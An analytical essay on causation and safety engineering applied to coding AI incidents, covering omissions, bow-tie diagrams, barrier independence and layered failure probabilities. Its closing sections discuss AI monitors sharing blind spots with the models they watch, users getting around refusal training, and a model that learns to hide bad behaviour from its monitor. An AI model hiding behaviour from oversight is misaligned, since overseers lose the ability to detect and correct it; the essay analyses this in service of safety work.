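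### What people were supposed to do

The legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that people pick out causes by looking for what is abnormal. In one of their examples, described in *Causality and Rights*, oxygen is a mere condition of a fire in a cinema, because cinemas always contain oxygen. But if oxygen leaks into part of a laboratory that the staff normally keep free of it, and a fire follows, the oxygen is a cause. Flora's omission is abnormal in the same way, because she normally waters the orchids.

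Beebee agrees with another legal scholar, Jane Stapleton, that abnormality doesn't fully explain which omissions people call causes. In some cases, people go by what somebody was supposed to do. If a man ignores his dog's eye infection and the dog goes blind, people call his neglect a cause even if he has always neglected the dog. If a rotten tree falls on some rare flowers, they single out the park ranger who had a legal duty to inspect it, even if it was the ranger's first day.

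McGrath tries several ways of making this exact. One proposed test is that an omission is a cause if the omitted act is the one that would most easily have happened. This test fails if Larry, a habitual liar, promises to water the plant with no intention of doing so, while a neighbour very nearly walks past and notices it drooping. The neighbour came closer to saving the plant, yet Larry's omission is the cause. Moral duty also fails as a test, because an alarm clock has no duties but can make someone late by failing to ring.

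Her final proposal is that an omission causes an event if the omitted act would have prevented the event, and if it would have been *normal* for that act to prevent it. (She adds a clause for further effects, such as the death of a bug that lived on the plant.) She calls something normal if it is supposed to happen under some standard that applies to the situation. Promises, biology, the design of a machine and a person's settled habits can set such standards. Something can be normal without being common, as when tadpoles are supposed to become frogs but most are eaten before they do.

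This fits safeguards well because it covers machines as well as people. A dose checker that has been offline for a year is still supposed to check doses.

Beebee had already considered a definition of this sort, and thought it a good description of how people talk but a poor account of causation. If norms are part of causation, what caused a death can depend on whose norms we use. Two people who disagree about whether a drug company could have foreseen a side effect would have to disagree about whether its failure to warn *caused* the injuries. McGrath replies that some standards are natural, such as those for how hearts should work, and that causation may involve norms more widely than philosophers like to think. She also allows that her proposal might describe only when people are willing to call an omission a cause. That would be enough for an incident database, because the people who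 maintain it need a rule for choosing which absences to record but don't have to settle the metaphysics.

Norms affect judgements about actions as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a case in which a university lets administrators take pens but not professors. A professor and an administrator each take a pen, and later the dean has none left to sign an important paper. It seems more natural to cite the professor as a cause. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) explains such judgements by proposing that norms influence which alternatives people consider relevant, and that people judge causes by thinking about those alternatives. If this is right, a coder who believes that companies ought to monitor their systems will readily imagine the monitored version of an incident, and will tend to see the lack of monitoring as a cause.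 A coder who thinks the product should never have existed will instead imagine a world without it.

### Producing harm and failing to prevent it

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Hall argues that the word "cause" covers two different relations. One event *produces* another if it helps bring it about through an unbroken series of intermediate events. One event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without the other. Usually both relations hold between a cause and its effect.

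One event can depend on another without being produced by it. Suppose Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. An enemy pilot would have shot Suzy down, but Billy shoots him down first, hundreds of miles away. Suzy notices nothing and bombs the target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, because without the shot it would not have happened. But nothing travels from Billy's guns to Suzy's plane or the target, so the shot doesn't help to produce the bombing. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

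Omissions work in the same way. Hall thinks causation by omission is only dependence, which explains why people are unsure whether to call it causation. In the pharmacy, the misread prescription produces the overdose through a wrong entry in the order record and a wrong box of tablets. The overdose also depends on the dose checker being offline, but the offline checker adds no event to the series that ends with the patient swallowing the tablets.

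This seems to be the distinction the assurance category needs, because it separates faults that produce harm from missing safeguards that only fail to prevent it. However, the distinction has two difficulties.

Many ordinary causes involve double prevention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Pam breaks a window by releasing the catch on a catapult. The catch was preventing the launch, and Pam only stopped it from doing so. It is awkward to deny that Pam broke the window, though some philosophers conclude that releasing a catch merely enables the launch. Software often works the same way. If a program pays every invoice that isn't on hold, a bug that deletes the holds sends money to fraudsters by removing an obstacle. Almost any engineer would call that bug the fault that started the trouble.

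The other difficulty is that AI faults are often omissions themselves. In Arnold and Toner's tanker scenario, the vision system fails to sound an alarm and there is no human lookout. The ship's engines and momentum produce the collision. Neither omission produces anything, so Hall's distinction gives no reason to call one the fault and the other a missing safeguard. The same will be true of many detection systems.

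Hall considers production the more central notion, but he counts dependence as a kind of causation, partly because of its role in explanations and decisions. People who want to prevent an accident from recurring care most about dependence, because they can use it to identify what they could change.

His story also shows how tracing an incident backwards can mislead. If the enemy pilot's alarm clock hadn't rung that morning, he would not have been in the air for Billy to shoot down, and if Billy hadn't shot him down, the bombing would not have happened. Yet the alarm clock did not cause the bombing, because if it hadn't rung, the pilot would have stayed in bed and Suzy would have bombed the target anyway. An investigator who asks "why?" at each step can mistake a factor like this for a cause, and should check whether the harm itself would still have happened without each factor.

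### The symmetry of the but-for test

The pharmacy case has only four combinations to consider:

| | Dose checker working | Dose checker offline |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescription read correctly** | No overdose | No overdose |
| **Prescription misread** | No overdose | Overdose |

The overdose happens only if the model misreads the prescription *and* the checker is offline. If either condition had been absent, there would have been no harm. Both therefore pass the but-for test, and the test alone can't rank one above the other. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, make the general point that if causation is dependence, everything an effect depends on is equally a cause of it. For example, an email goes out because someone presses "send" and equally because electricity reaches the laptop.

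Any ranking therefore needs another basis. The order of events can't provide one, because the checker may have gone offline weeks before the clinic changed its form. Abnormality can, but it doesn't always produce the expected ranking. Suppose the model misreads a few doses every day, and the checker has caught all of them for two years. On the day of the overdose, the unusual event is that the checker is offline. By Hart and Honoré's standard, the checker's absence is the cause, and the misreading is a background condition, like the oxygen in the cinema.

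In Lewis's later theory, one thing can be more of a cause than another, depending on how much the details of the effect would change if the details of the cause changed. If the model had read 0.5 mg as 3 mg, the patient would have been less ill, and if it had read 50 mg, the patient would have died. A working checker could only have blocked the order or let it through. The misreading is therefore more of a cause, because it influences how bad the harm is as well as whether it happens. But this result depends on the type of safeguard. If the missing device had been one that reduces large doses to a set limit, the patient's condition would have varied with the limit, and the device's absence would have had much the same sort of influence as the misreading.

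Safety engineers who draw bow tie diagrams settle the ranking with a separate rule about what may count as a threat. In law, a ranking may not be necessary. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, examines the legal theorist Andrew Simester's view of cases such as a doctor withholding treatment from someone an attacker has wounded. Simester accepts that an omission can cause a result, but denies that one person's failure to prevent it relieves another of causal responsibility, so the attacker is no less a cause of the death. By analogy, recording a missing safeguard needn't reduce the weight given to the fault, although dividing 100% among the codes does reduce it. Stark asks for a better explanation of why the law should treat omissions as causes at all, when it could treat them as a separate ground of responsibility. Databases could likewise record missing safeguards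 separately from causes.

### When there is more than one safeguard

The but-for test can give odd answers when there are several safeguards. Suppose the dose checker and a pharmacist both should have caught the error, and either could have stopped the order alone, but both missed it. Fixing either one would have been enough, so each failure was a but-for cause. Counting the misreading, the incident has three causes, and with ten such safeguards it would have eleven.

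Now suppose the chain has an alarm and a cancel button, and stopping an order requires both. Both are broken. If only the alarm had been repaired, it would have alerted a pharmacist who had no way to cancel the order. If only the button had been repaired, nobody would have known to press it. Neither failure passes the but-for test alone, although together they made the overdose possible.

| Safeguards that failed | Repair only the first | Repair only the second | But-for causes among them |
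|---|---|---|---|
| Checker and pharmacist, either sufficient | No overdose | No overdose | Both |
| Alarm and cancel button, both necessary | Overdose | Overdose | Neither alone |

A pharmacy with two separate chances to stop the error therefore gets two missing-safeguard causes, while a pharmacy with only one chance, broken in two places, gets none. A coder can avoid this by asking about the protective function as a whole, that is, whether the overdose would have happened if the pharmacy had been able to both detect the error and cancel the order. That gives one answer per function, however many parts it has.

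Some missing safeguards would have made no difference. If the offline checker flagged only doses above 10 mg, it would have passed the 5 mg order. If the pharmacist had just dismissed fifty false alarms and would have dismissed the next alert, the checker would not have stopped the order either. McGrath describes a similar case in which Barry doesn't turn on a sprinkler system that would have broken down before any water reached the plant. She finds it much less clear that his omission caused the plant's death.

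English courts have faced the same question. LawTeacher's *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* describes a 1968 case in which a man went to hospital after vomiting. The doctor on duty didn't see him and advised by telephone that he should go home. He died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later. The hospital admitted that it had failed in its duty, but his widow lost because he would probably have died even if the doctor had examined and treated him. An incident database should be able to record both the failure and the fact that it was not a but-for cause of the death, because an examination might save the next patient.

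Often we can give only a probability that the missing safeguard made the difference. If the checker catches 80% of errors like this one, its absence made the difference in about four out of five such overdoses, but usually nobody can tell which ones.

Backup safeguards cause a related problem for near misses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, James Bond shoots down a missile heading for a villain's compound, but the compound has a defence system that would have stopped it anyway. By the but-for test, Bond's shot made no difference. Yet if people were asked whether Bond or the defence system saved the compound, they would naturally say Bond. Likewise, if the dose checker blocks an order that a pharmacist would certainly have caught, the record should show that the checker stopped it, even though removing the checker wouldn't have changed the outcome.

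### Which safeguards people had reason to expect

The second step of the argument was that, for any incident, some possible safeguard would have stopped it. This is true if "possible" includes everything anyone can imagine. Beebee points out that the orchids would have survived if the roof had leaked in the right place, or if a cow had got into the house and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail. Similarly, the patient would have been fine if a doctor had telephoned before the patient took the first tablet, or if Parliament had banned machines from reading prescriptions. A coder who recorded the absence of these safeguards would learn nothing about the pharmacy.

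It is more informative to record the absence of a safeguard that somebody had reason to expect. There are several possible reasons:

- A law, technical standard, contract or company procedure *required* it.
- The developer or operator *promised* it, for instance by telling clinics that a pharmacist reviews every order.
- It was *customary*, because similar organisations normally had it or this one normally used it.

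If "missing assurance" means the lack of any imaginable safeguard, the conclusion follows, but the code applies to every record and so can't distinguish between them. If it means the lack of an *expected* safeguard, the conclusion is informative, but the second step is false, because an accident can happen with every expected safeguard in place. Suppose 5 mg is a common dose of this drug for other patients, the checker meets the industry standard, and a pharmacist reviews the order as procedure requires. Neither flags the order, because it looks normal. Someone could design a better check afterwards, but no expected check was missing.

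A coder could therefore count a missing safeguard as a cause only after answering four questions:

1. Which specific safeguard was missing or not working?
2. What rule, promise or established practice called for it before the incident?
3. Did a demand on it occur?
4. Would it probably have prevented the harm if it had worked?

The first question excludes a vague complaint that "monitoring was inadequate". The last excludes the sprinkler and the checker set to 10 mg.

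One objection is that coders will disagree about the second question. McGrath admits that standards conflict, since lobsters are supposed to be on the sea floor according to biology but in the tank according to the fishmonger. Custom is also vague. Beebee imagines that Flora always stops doing favours after about a month, and asks whether it is normal for her to stop watering on day thirty. And if a single standard is enough, as it is for McGrath, a determined coder can probably find one.

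The best reply is that the coder can write the norm down. A second coder can't check the label "assurance failure", but can check the statement "The vendor's manual requires the dose checker to be running whenever the model is in use, and it was off." Anyone who thinks the manual set an unreasonable standard can say so. Writing down norms won't make people agree about them, but it will show whether they disagree about what happened or about what should have happened. It also discourages hindsight, because the norm has to be older than the incident. Stapleton thinks it silly to say that a drug company's failure to warn of an unforeseeable risk caused the injuries. It would be just as silly to say that an accident was caused by the lack of a safeguard that the industry invented in response to it.

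A more serious problem is that a count of missing expected safeguards partly measures how many expectations exist. New uses of AI often have few rules or customs, so a company operating where nobody has set any standards could have no "missing" safeguards, while a hospital with a thick rulebook could have many. Coders could reduce the problem by marking "no applicable standard found" separately from "all expected safeguards present", since the first may be a reason to write a standard.

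The criterion also won't satisfy everyone as a theory of causation. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that mechanisms built on double prevention are counterexamples to theories of this kind. Pam's catapult suggests why. When she fires it, the catch is supposed to be out of the way, so its absence is normal, yet that absence seems to be part of why the rock flies. Coders can concede this, because they only need to decide which missing safeguards are worth recording in the database.

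### Safeguards that start the harm

A safeguard can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. Suppose a monitor on a driverless lorry reports a brake fault that doesn't exist and stops the lorry in the fast lane of a motorway, where a car hits it. The brakes were fine, so there was no real demand on the monitor. Its false alarm is the initiating cause, and it produces the crash in Hall's sense, through a series of events from the alarm to the stationary lorry to the collision. (If a broken sensor misled the monitor, the sensor fault came first and the monitor passed the error on.)

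The doubts about omissions don't apply here, because the monitor acted. A coder can record the action as an ordinary malfunction, probably a robustness failure, in a component that is also a safeguard. If the monitor was supposed to check with a remote operator before stopping in traffic, and the operator's link was down, that link is a missing safeguard against the monitor's malfunction.

Putting such crashes under assurance could lead people to the wrong repair. A fleet might have brake faults that would cause 10 crashes a year without monitoring. A monitor prevents 9 of them, but it also stops lorries without faults 200 times a year, and 1 in 50 of those stops leads to a crash, which adds 4. The monitor is still worth having, because it cuts the total from 10 crashes a year to 5. But if coders apply the assurance label whenever a safeguard goes wrong, all 5 crashes get it. The total then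 looks like a case for a more sensitive monitor, even though 4 of the 5 crashes happened because the monitor stopped a lorry that had nothing wrong with it.

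## How safety engineering separates causes from barriers

The misread prescription and the offline dose checker are equally causes of the overdose under the but-for test. Safety engineers distinguish them by deciding, before any accident, which parts of a system are barriers. They record barrier failures separately from causes, so nobody has to argue afterwards about whether the offline checker was a cause or a failed barrier.

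### From energy to Swiss cheese

The barrier idea comes partly from research on injuries. Haddon (1980), in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, credits the psychologist James Gibson with the central insight, in 1961, that injuries "can be produced only by some energy interchange". A fall involves mechanical energy, and a burn involves thermal energy. William Haddon, a physician who reached much the same conclusion independently a few months later, thought earlier researchers had misidentified the causes of injuries. One of them had compared a loose board in a home accident to a germ, even though people can break a leg without a loose board but never without mechanical energy.

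The resulting model has three parts: a source of energy, a person it could hurt, and a barrier between them. A barrier in this literal sense is only one of ten strategies that Haddon listed for preventing harm. Queensland Health applies the list to falls and gives a hip protector as its example of a material barrier. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) describes some of the other strategies, such as never building up the energy, or keeping people away from it with pavements and raised power lines.

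Haddon also admired Hugh De Haven, who published a study in 1942 of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. Most earlier researchers had looked for the failings that led people into accidents, but De Haven studied the impact. Haddon credits this work with showing that a substantial majority of people killed in vehicle crashes would have survived in vehicles designed to protect them better. A good car interior protects a passenger whether the driver fell asleep or a tyre burst. De Haven could therefore study the protection without knowing what caused the crash or treating a hard dashboard as its cause.

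Energy is an awkward starting point for AI because an algorithm can harm people without transferring energy to them, for example by wrongly accusing them of fraud. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006), a review of how different industries use the term, describes another approach that suits such cases better. This approach divides an accident into phases, from normal operation to the final damage, and treats anything that stops one phase from leading to the next as a barrier.

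James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of this sort. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close over time, and that harm occurs when they line up. Reason distinguished two types of hole, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks*. Active failures are errors or violations by front-line workers, such as the pharmacist handing over the tablets despite a warning. Latent failures, or latent conditions, lie further back, in bad management decisions or flawed design, such as the pharmacy chain's decision to buy a checker that gives no sign when it goes offline.

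The Swiss cheese picture shows that an accident can need several failures, but people can draw almost any shortcoming as a slice or a hole. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, reproduce a Swiss cheese diagram of the Texas City refinery explosion with 17 management and equipment problems, and point out that not all were failed barriers. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and its results. A coder who used the Swiss cheese model would find missing assurance in every incident, because in that model harm only gets through if every slice has a hole.

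### What counts as a barrier

Sklet found no definition of a barrier that all industries accepted, and proposed defining it as a means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". The word "planned" implies that somebody intended the barrier at least partly to reduce risk. This excludes Beebee's cow, which might save the orchids with a flick of its tail but which nobody put in the house for that purpose.

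Sklet also separates three things that people often call "the barrier":

- A *barrier function* is the job, which a verb and a noun can usually describe, such as "stop engine".
- A *barrier system* is whatever performs the job.
- A *barrier element* is a part of that system that can't do the job alone.

This resolves the pharmacy case, in which the alarm and the cancel button were both broken and neither fault was a but-for cause of the overdose. The alarm and the button are two elements of one system whose function is to stop wrong orders. A coder would record one failed barrier and could list both broken elements under it.

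A barrier function must also have a direct effect on the accident. Sklet uses the term *risk influencing factor* for anything with at most an indirect effect, such as a checker's competence or the testing of gas detectors. Both matter a great deal, but only because they change how well some barrier works. Sklet reports the concern that almost everything could count as a barrier under a broad definition, and observes that diagrams in one Swedish method of accident investigation seem to include nearly every organisational influence as a barrier. By Sklet's test, pre-release evaluations and a company's reviewer training would usually be risk influencing factors.

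Engineers can also record the absence of an expected barrier without treating every imaginable barrier as missing. Sklet cites US Department of Energy guidance under which accident investigators report how existing barriers performed, which went unused, and which *required* barriers were missing.

### The parts of a bow tie

A bow tie diagram puts causes and barriers in separate positions. It is named for its shape, with several possible causes on the left narrowing to one central event, which spreads out to several possible outcomes on the right. Bow ties go back at least to the 1980s. They became popular after the official inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, an explosion on a North Sea oil platform, criticised the industry's understanding of its own risks.

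For years, every company had its own rules for drawing them. The standard reference is now CCPS's *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American engineering body, published jointly with Britain's Energy Institute. Members of the committee behind the book set out its main definitions in a conference paper, *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017). Their worked example is a petrol storage tank, and the pharmacy fits the same terms:

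| Part | Meaning | Petrol tank | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An activity or material that could do harm | Storing petrol in a tank | Dispensing strong medicines |
| Threat | Something that could bring about the top event | Pumping in more than the tank holds | The model misreads a dose |
| Top event | The moment when people lose control of the hazard | The tank overflows | The wrong tablets leave the shop |
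| Consequence | The harm that may follow | Fire, polluted water | The patient goes to hospital |
| Prevention barrier | Stops a threat from reaching the top event | An alarm and an operator who shuts off the flow | The dose checker blocks the order |
| Mitigation barrier | Prevents or reduces harm after the top event | A wall around the tank that holds the spill | A pharmacist notices and phones the patient |
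| Degradation factor | Weakens or defeats a barrier | The alarm breaks | A software update takes the checker offline |
| Degradation control | Keeps a degradation factor from defeating the barrier | Regular maintenance | A daily test of the checker |

(Manton and colleagues called the last row "safeguards", but the committee changed the term before publication.)

Degradation factors have their own branch, which leads to a barrier and not to the top event. Manton and colleagues mention two fuel depot accidents that show why this is useful. At Buncefield in England in 2005, maintenance a few months earlier had left a tank's overfill switch wrongly set, so it couldn't shut off the flow when the tank was full. A very similar accident happened in 2009 at a Caribbean Petroleum depot that had no such switch. The top event was the same, but the English company needed better maintenance checks, while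 the Caribbean one needed to buy a switch.

The Buncefield fire also damaged the mitigation barriers. It melted the sealant in the walls around the tanks, and burning petrol escaped through the gaps. Sklet uses "robustness" for a barrier's ability to keep working under accident conditions. This is close to the word's meaning in AI, but Sklet applies it to the protection instead of the system that went wrong.

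### Why a failed barrier can't be a threat

The most important rule for the assurance category is that a threat, which goes on the left of the diagram, must be enough on its own to cause the top event if no barriers are in place. Manton and colleagues, who set this rule, conclude that a threat can't be the failure or absence of a barrier. For example, nobody loses control of a car standing in a garage when its brakes fail, so the threat is driving at speed rather than brake failure.

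Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, has the same rule in its guidance on bow ties, *Chapter 14 Annex D*: "Causes are not control failures". People evidently break the rule often, since *Common Bow Tie Errors and How CCPS Concept Book Rectifies* (2018) lists degradation factors on the main pathway as an error.

Human error causes the same confusion. In *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management*, McLeod and Randle (2017) complain that analysts commonly draw it as a threat. In their example of a crane lifting a heavy load, the threat is a lift that exceeds the crane's capacity, and the procedure for planning lifts is a barrier against it. An error by the driver is one of several things that could defeat the procedure, so they draw it as a degradation factor, with the driver's training and communications among the controls. They think that treating the error as a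 threat leads companies to concentrate on preventing mistakes when they should be strengthening the real barriers.

An assurance failure, as defined, doesn't meet the requirement for a threat. If a system is behaving correctly, nothing goes wrong merely because nobody can monitor or control it. An engineer would therefore look for another threat and draw the inadequate monitoring as a failed or absent barrier on the line leading from it. Also drawing the monitoring as a threat would count one fact twice, as happens with the incident codes.

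The rule may not reveal a natural difference between a threat and a failed barrier, though, since the overdose needed both the misreading and the offline checker. The rule separates them only because it imagines each threat with no barriers in place. If engineers instead imagined a pharmacy with every barrier working, the misreading would fail the test too. So the rule works only after somebody has decided which things are barriers. Sklet's requirement that a barrier have a planned protective purpose gives them a basis for deciding, since the chain installed the checker to catch errors and the model to read prescriptions.

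That basis is good enough for most records, but some are awkward. Manton and colleagues say that an open valve is a form of failed barrier and so can't be a threat, but they accept "starting operation with isolation valve(s) in incorrect position" as one. The longer wording is more useful because it describes an event that could cause a leak by itself, but it still contains a failed barrier. A coder could similarly turn missing assurance into a threat by writing "operating the model without a working monitor". The best way to prevent this is probably to ask whether the operation would be dangerous if the model gave only correct outputs. If not, the threat is a wrong output, and the missing monitor is still a failed barrier that comes after it.

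Classification also depends on where the analyst puts the centre of the diagram. In Sklet's example, a shutdown system that protects against high pressure is preventive if the event in question is a gas release, but protective if the event is the high pressure itself. An AI output filter behaves the same way. If the top event is "the model generates dangerous instructions", the filter is a mitigation barrier, and if it is "a user receives dangerous instructions", the filter is a prevention barrier. Either choice works, but two coders who choose differently will produce totals that nobody can compare. (The filter is a barrier in both.)

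The order of events doesn't determine which one is the initiating cause. Under DASA, a cause can lie dormant, like a programming fault that has no effect until a particular circumstance arises. A flaw in a model's objective could therefore be the initiating cause of an incident even if the monitor broke months after training and the harm came later.

### Detect, decide and act

Unlike a wall, which works just by being in place, an active barrier has to do something. Manton and colleagues divide this into three steps: the barrier must *detect* that something is wrong, *decide* what to do, and *act* to stop it. Hardware, people or both may perform these steps, but a measure that covers only one or two of them is an incomplete barrier.

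Detection alone is therefore not enough to count as a barrier. DASA gives the example of a fire detection system, which does not put out the fire. Automatic detection combined with fire suppression would be a barrier. People can also make the opposite mistake of listing an emergency valve as a barrier when it has no sensor or controller to close it.

Leaving the parts separate makes a site look safer than it is. Johnson and colleagues show a drilling contractor's bow-tie diagram with 20 supposed prevention barriers and 32 supposed mitigation barriers, and say that applying the rules carefully usually leaves between one and five on each threat line. *Are You as Safe as You Think You Are?*, by the consultants Rowe and Shaw, describes reducing a single line from more than ten barriers to two or three. Some of the experienced engineers and managers at these sites said afterwards that they felt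 less sure of their safety, although only the diagram had changed.

The three pharmacy failures that looked like missing assurance each occurred at a different step of the barrier. Detection failed when the checker was offline. The decision failed when the pharmacist dismissed a correct warning, with the earlier false alarms as a degradation factor. Only the action failed when the dispensing machine accepted no cancellations. Each case is one failed barrier, and the coder can record which of its steps needs repair.

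Most uses of interpretability are not barriers by this standard. Suppose researchers find a pattern inside a language model that tends to appear when the model is about to give false medical advice. The discovery doesn't protect anyone until someone builds a tool that monitors the pattern and withholds the answer when the pattern exceeds a set threshold. That tool is a barrier, and its detector comes from interpretability research. If the researchers instead use the pattern to retrain the model, they may reduce false answers, but they are working on the initiating cause.

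"Monitoring" is harder to classify because people use the word for both the detector and the whole barrier. A dashboard of harmful outputs is only a detector, while a classifier that blocks an answer before the user sees it covers all three steps. Timing also matters. Sklet lists response time among the properties engineers should specify for a barrier, measured from the deviation that should trigger it until it has completed its function. It would be useful for an incident record to show whether a perfectly working monitor could have acted before the harm.

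### Multiplying the layers

Engineers can attach numbers to these lines with a method called layer of protection analysis. CCPS describes it as taking one scenario at a time, a single pairing of a cause with a consequence, and using preset values for how often the cause occurs and how often each layer of protection fails. The basic formula is

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

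where PFD is a layer's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on an occasion when it should act.

Suppose a company's model produces 10 harmful outputs a year. An automatic monitor misses 10% of them, and a human reviewer misses 20% of those that get past the monitor. The expected number of incidents is 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Without the monitor, the company would expect 10 × 0.2 = 2 a year.

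Neither layer would rate well by the standards of a chemical plant. Sklet reproduces the scale from IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries. The lowest grade requires a system to fail on fewer than one demand in ten, and the highest requires fewer than one in ten thousand.

Halving either the number of harmful outputs or the monitor's miss rate would reduce the result to 0.1 incidents a year, so the formula gives no reason to prefer fixing a cause to fixing a barrier. But the initiating frequency is a number of events per year, whereas a PFD is a probability with no unit of time. A failed monitor can let through every harmful output the model produces, but it can't add to them. Even with no barriers, the company would have only the 10 incidents a year that start with the model, and it would have none if the model stopped producing harmful outputs,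 however bad the barriers were.

The example also shows how little we can learn about barriers from incident codes. In five years, the company's model produces about 50 harmful outputs, and the two layers stop 49. The remaining one becomes an incident, recorded as a harmful output that both the monitor and the reviewer missed. Suppose the company improves the monitor until it misses only 1% of harmful outputs. Incidents fall to one every fifty years, but a database of harm would still show a failed monitor in 100% of the company's records, because an output that the monitor catches never becomes an incident. To estimate how often the monitor fails, somebody would also have to count the harmful outputs it caught, which means recording near misses.

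A PFD also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. *Level of confidence of a safety barrier*, from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), defines the figure for stated conditions, a stated period, and a given effectiveness and response time. Sklet uses gas detectors to explain the difference between effectiveness and reliability. Their number and location affect their effectiveness at finding gas, while their reliability is the chance that they give a signal if gas reaches them. A monitor trained only on English may never go offline and still miss every harmful output in Welsh. Its 10% average would be a poor guide for a company whose customers mostly use Welsh.

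### When the layers fail together

Multiplying the monitor's miss rate by the reviewer's gives the chance that both miss an output only if the reviewer's rate is the rate for outputs the monitor has already missed. Analysts often use the reviewer's overall miss rate instead, which is valid only if the two layers are independent.

Suppose the reviewer relies on the monitor and never questions an output that it has passed. Out of 10 harmful outputs, the monitor misses one, so the reviewer misses that one too. The reviewer also overlooks one of the nine that the monitor flagged. Tested separately, the monitor still misses 10% and the reviewer still misses 20%. Together they miss 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 50:

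| Arrangement | Calculation | Incidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and reviewer, independent | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reviewer only | 10 × 0.2 | 2 |
| Monitor only | 10 × 0.1 | 1 |
| Reviewer misses everything the monitor misses | 10 × 0.1 × 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the company pays for a reviewer who prevents no incidents. It would not discover this by testing the two layers separately.

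Layers can also share equipment. Rowe and Shaw describe two types of flame detector that report to one control panel. The detectors don't count as two barriers, because a fault in the panel disables both. If the company's monitor and the reviewer's screen share a server that is down 5% of the time, and the model keeps answering users during outages, the combined miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, or 0.69 incidents a year. This is more than three times the original estimate. Drawing on years of work with hazardous sites, Beale reports in *Building Better Bowties* that most of the controls people list depend on a single system or person.

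For the same reason, a barrier must be independent of the threat it guards against. DASA gives the example of a system that runs on engine power, which can't be an effective control against engine failure. A control whose failure starts a scenario has a PFD of 1 in that scenario, so an analyst can't also credit it as protection. If a tank's level gauge both controls the pump and sets off the overfill alarm, a stuck gauge keeps the pump running and the alarm silent. Johnson and colleagues would count process control and an alarm as two barriers only if they had separate instruments.

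An AI monitor can likewise be a cause in some incidents and a barrier in others. Suppose the company lets its monitor rewrite answers as well as block them, and three times a year it turns a harmless answer into a harmful one. The reviewer is then the only remaining barrier and misses 20% of harmful answers, so these errors lead to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 incidents a year. An analyst who credited the monitor with catching 90% of its own mistakes would wrongly get 0.06. The monitor is the initiating cause in these three cases and a barrier in the ten that start with the model. A coder should therefore assign roles separately for each incident rather than use a fixed list of components.

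### Where AI strains the model

Google DeepMind, whose researchers introduced the assurance category in 2018, has since described AI safety in terms much closer to a bow tie. Its plan for highly capable systems, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), has two lines of defence against misaligned models, meaning models that knowingly cause harm their developers didn't intend. The first is training, which should produce a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals. The second is a set of measures around the model, such as monitoring and access control, which should limit the harm if training fails.

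In layer-of-protection terms, the first line lowers the initiating frequency and the second lowers the chance that a harmful action gets through. If a model with harmful goals gets past the first line, the phrase "line of defence" could still lead a coder to record those goals as a failed barrier, when they are the initiating cause. Oversight appears in both lines, since people and other AI systems judge a model's behaviour to train it and also watch it in use. Shah and colleagues list interpretability separately as an "enabler" that can strengthen other measures, much like Sklet's risk influencing factors.

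Refusal training is hard to place on either side of the distinction between causes and barriers. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and Shah and colleagues count this as protection against misuse. If a user asks for help with a cyberattack, the request is the threat and the refusal is a barrier, because the model detects the request, decides against it and declines. But the refusal is also ordinary model behaviour, since the same network produces the model's helpful answers. If a user gets around it with an oddly worded prompt, one coder could record a robustness failure, because an unusual input made the model misbehave, and another could record a failed barrier against misuse.

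Sklet points out that a pipe's main function is to carry oil or gas, and that keeping it from escaping is an additional barrier function. Some engineers call a protection *inherent* if it is part of the design, like a thicker vessel wall, and *add-on* if it exists only for safety, like a sprinkler. Refusal training is inherent. Whether it is also a barrier depends on what started the incident. It can be a barrier against a malicious user, because the threat comes from outside the model. But if the model gives an innocent user dangerous medical advice, its tendency to refuse is part of the behaviour that went wrong, so someone classifying the incident shouldn't count it as an independent layer of protection.

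Shah and colleagues plan to use AI for oversight because they expect that people alone won't be able to supervise sufficiently powerful systems. But an AI monitor may share blind spots with the model it watches if it is a copy or close relative of that model. CCPS defines independence as the lack of any significant common mode of failure that would weaken two barriers at once, and a shared misunderstanding is a common mode of failure. Suppose 4 of the company's 10 harmful outputs a year come from a false belief that the monitor shares. If the monitor misses all 4 and 10% of the other 6, it passes 4.6 harmful outputs a year instead of 1. If an independent reviewer then misses 20% of those, the result is 0.92 incidents a year.

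Such a monitor can still be useful. In this example it stops more than half of the harmful outputs. It may also have information that the first model lacked, or instructions to look for particular problems. But to calculate the monitor's value, the company would need to measure how often it misses the errors that this particular model makes, rather than multiply two miss rates from separate tests.

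The model may also adapt to the monitor. Installing a gas detector doesn't change how a leak behaves, so engineers can use a preset PFD for as long as the detector stays in good condition. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor's verdicts to train the model, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The monitor's miss rate would then rise even though the monitor hadn't changed. Bow ties can represent this as a degradation factor, though an unusual one, because it comes from an attempt to reduce the threat.

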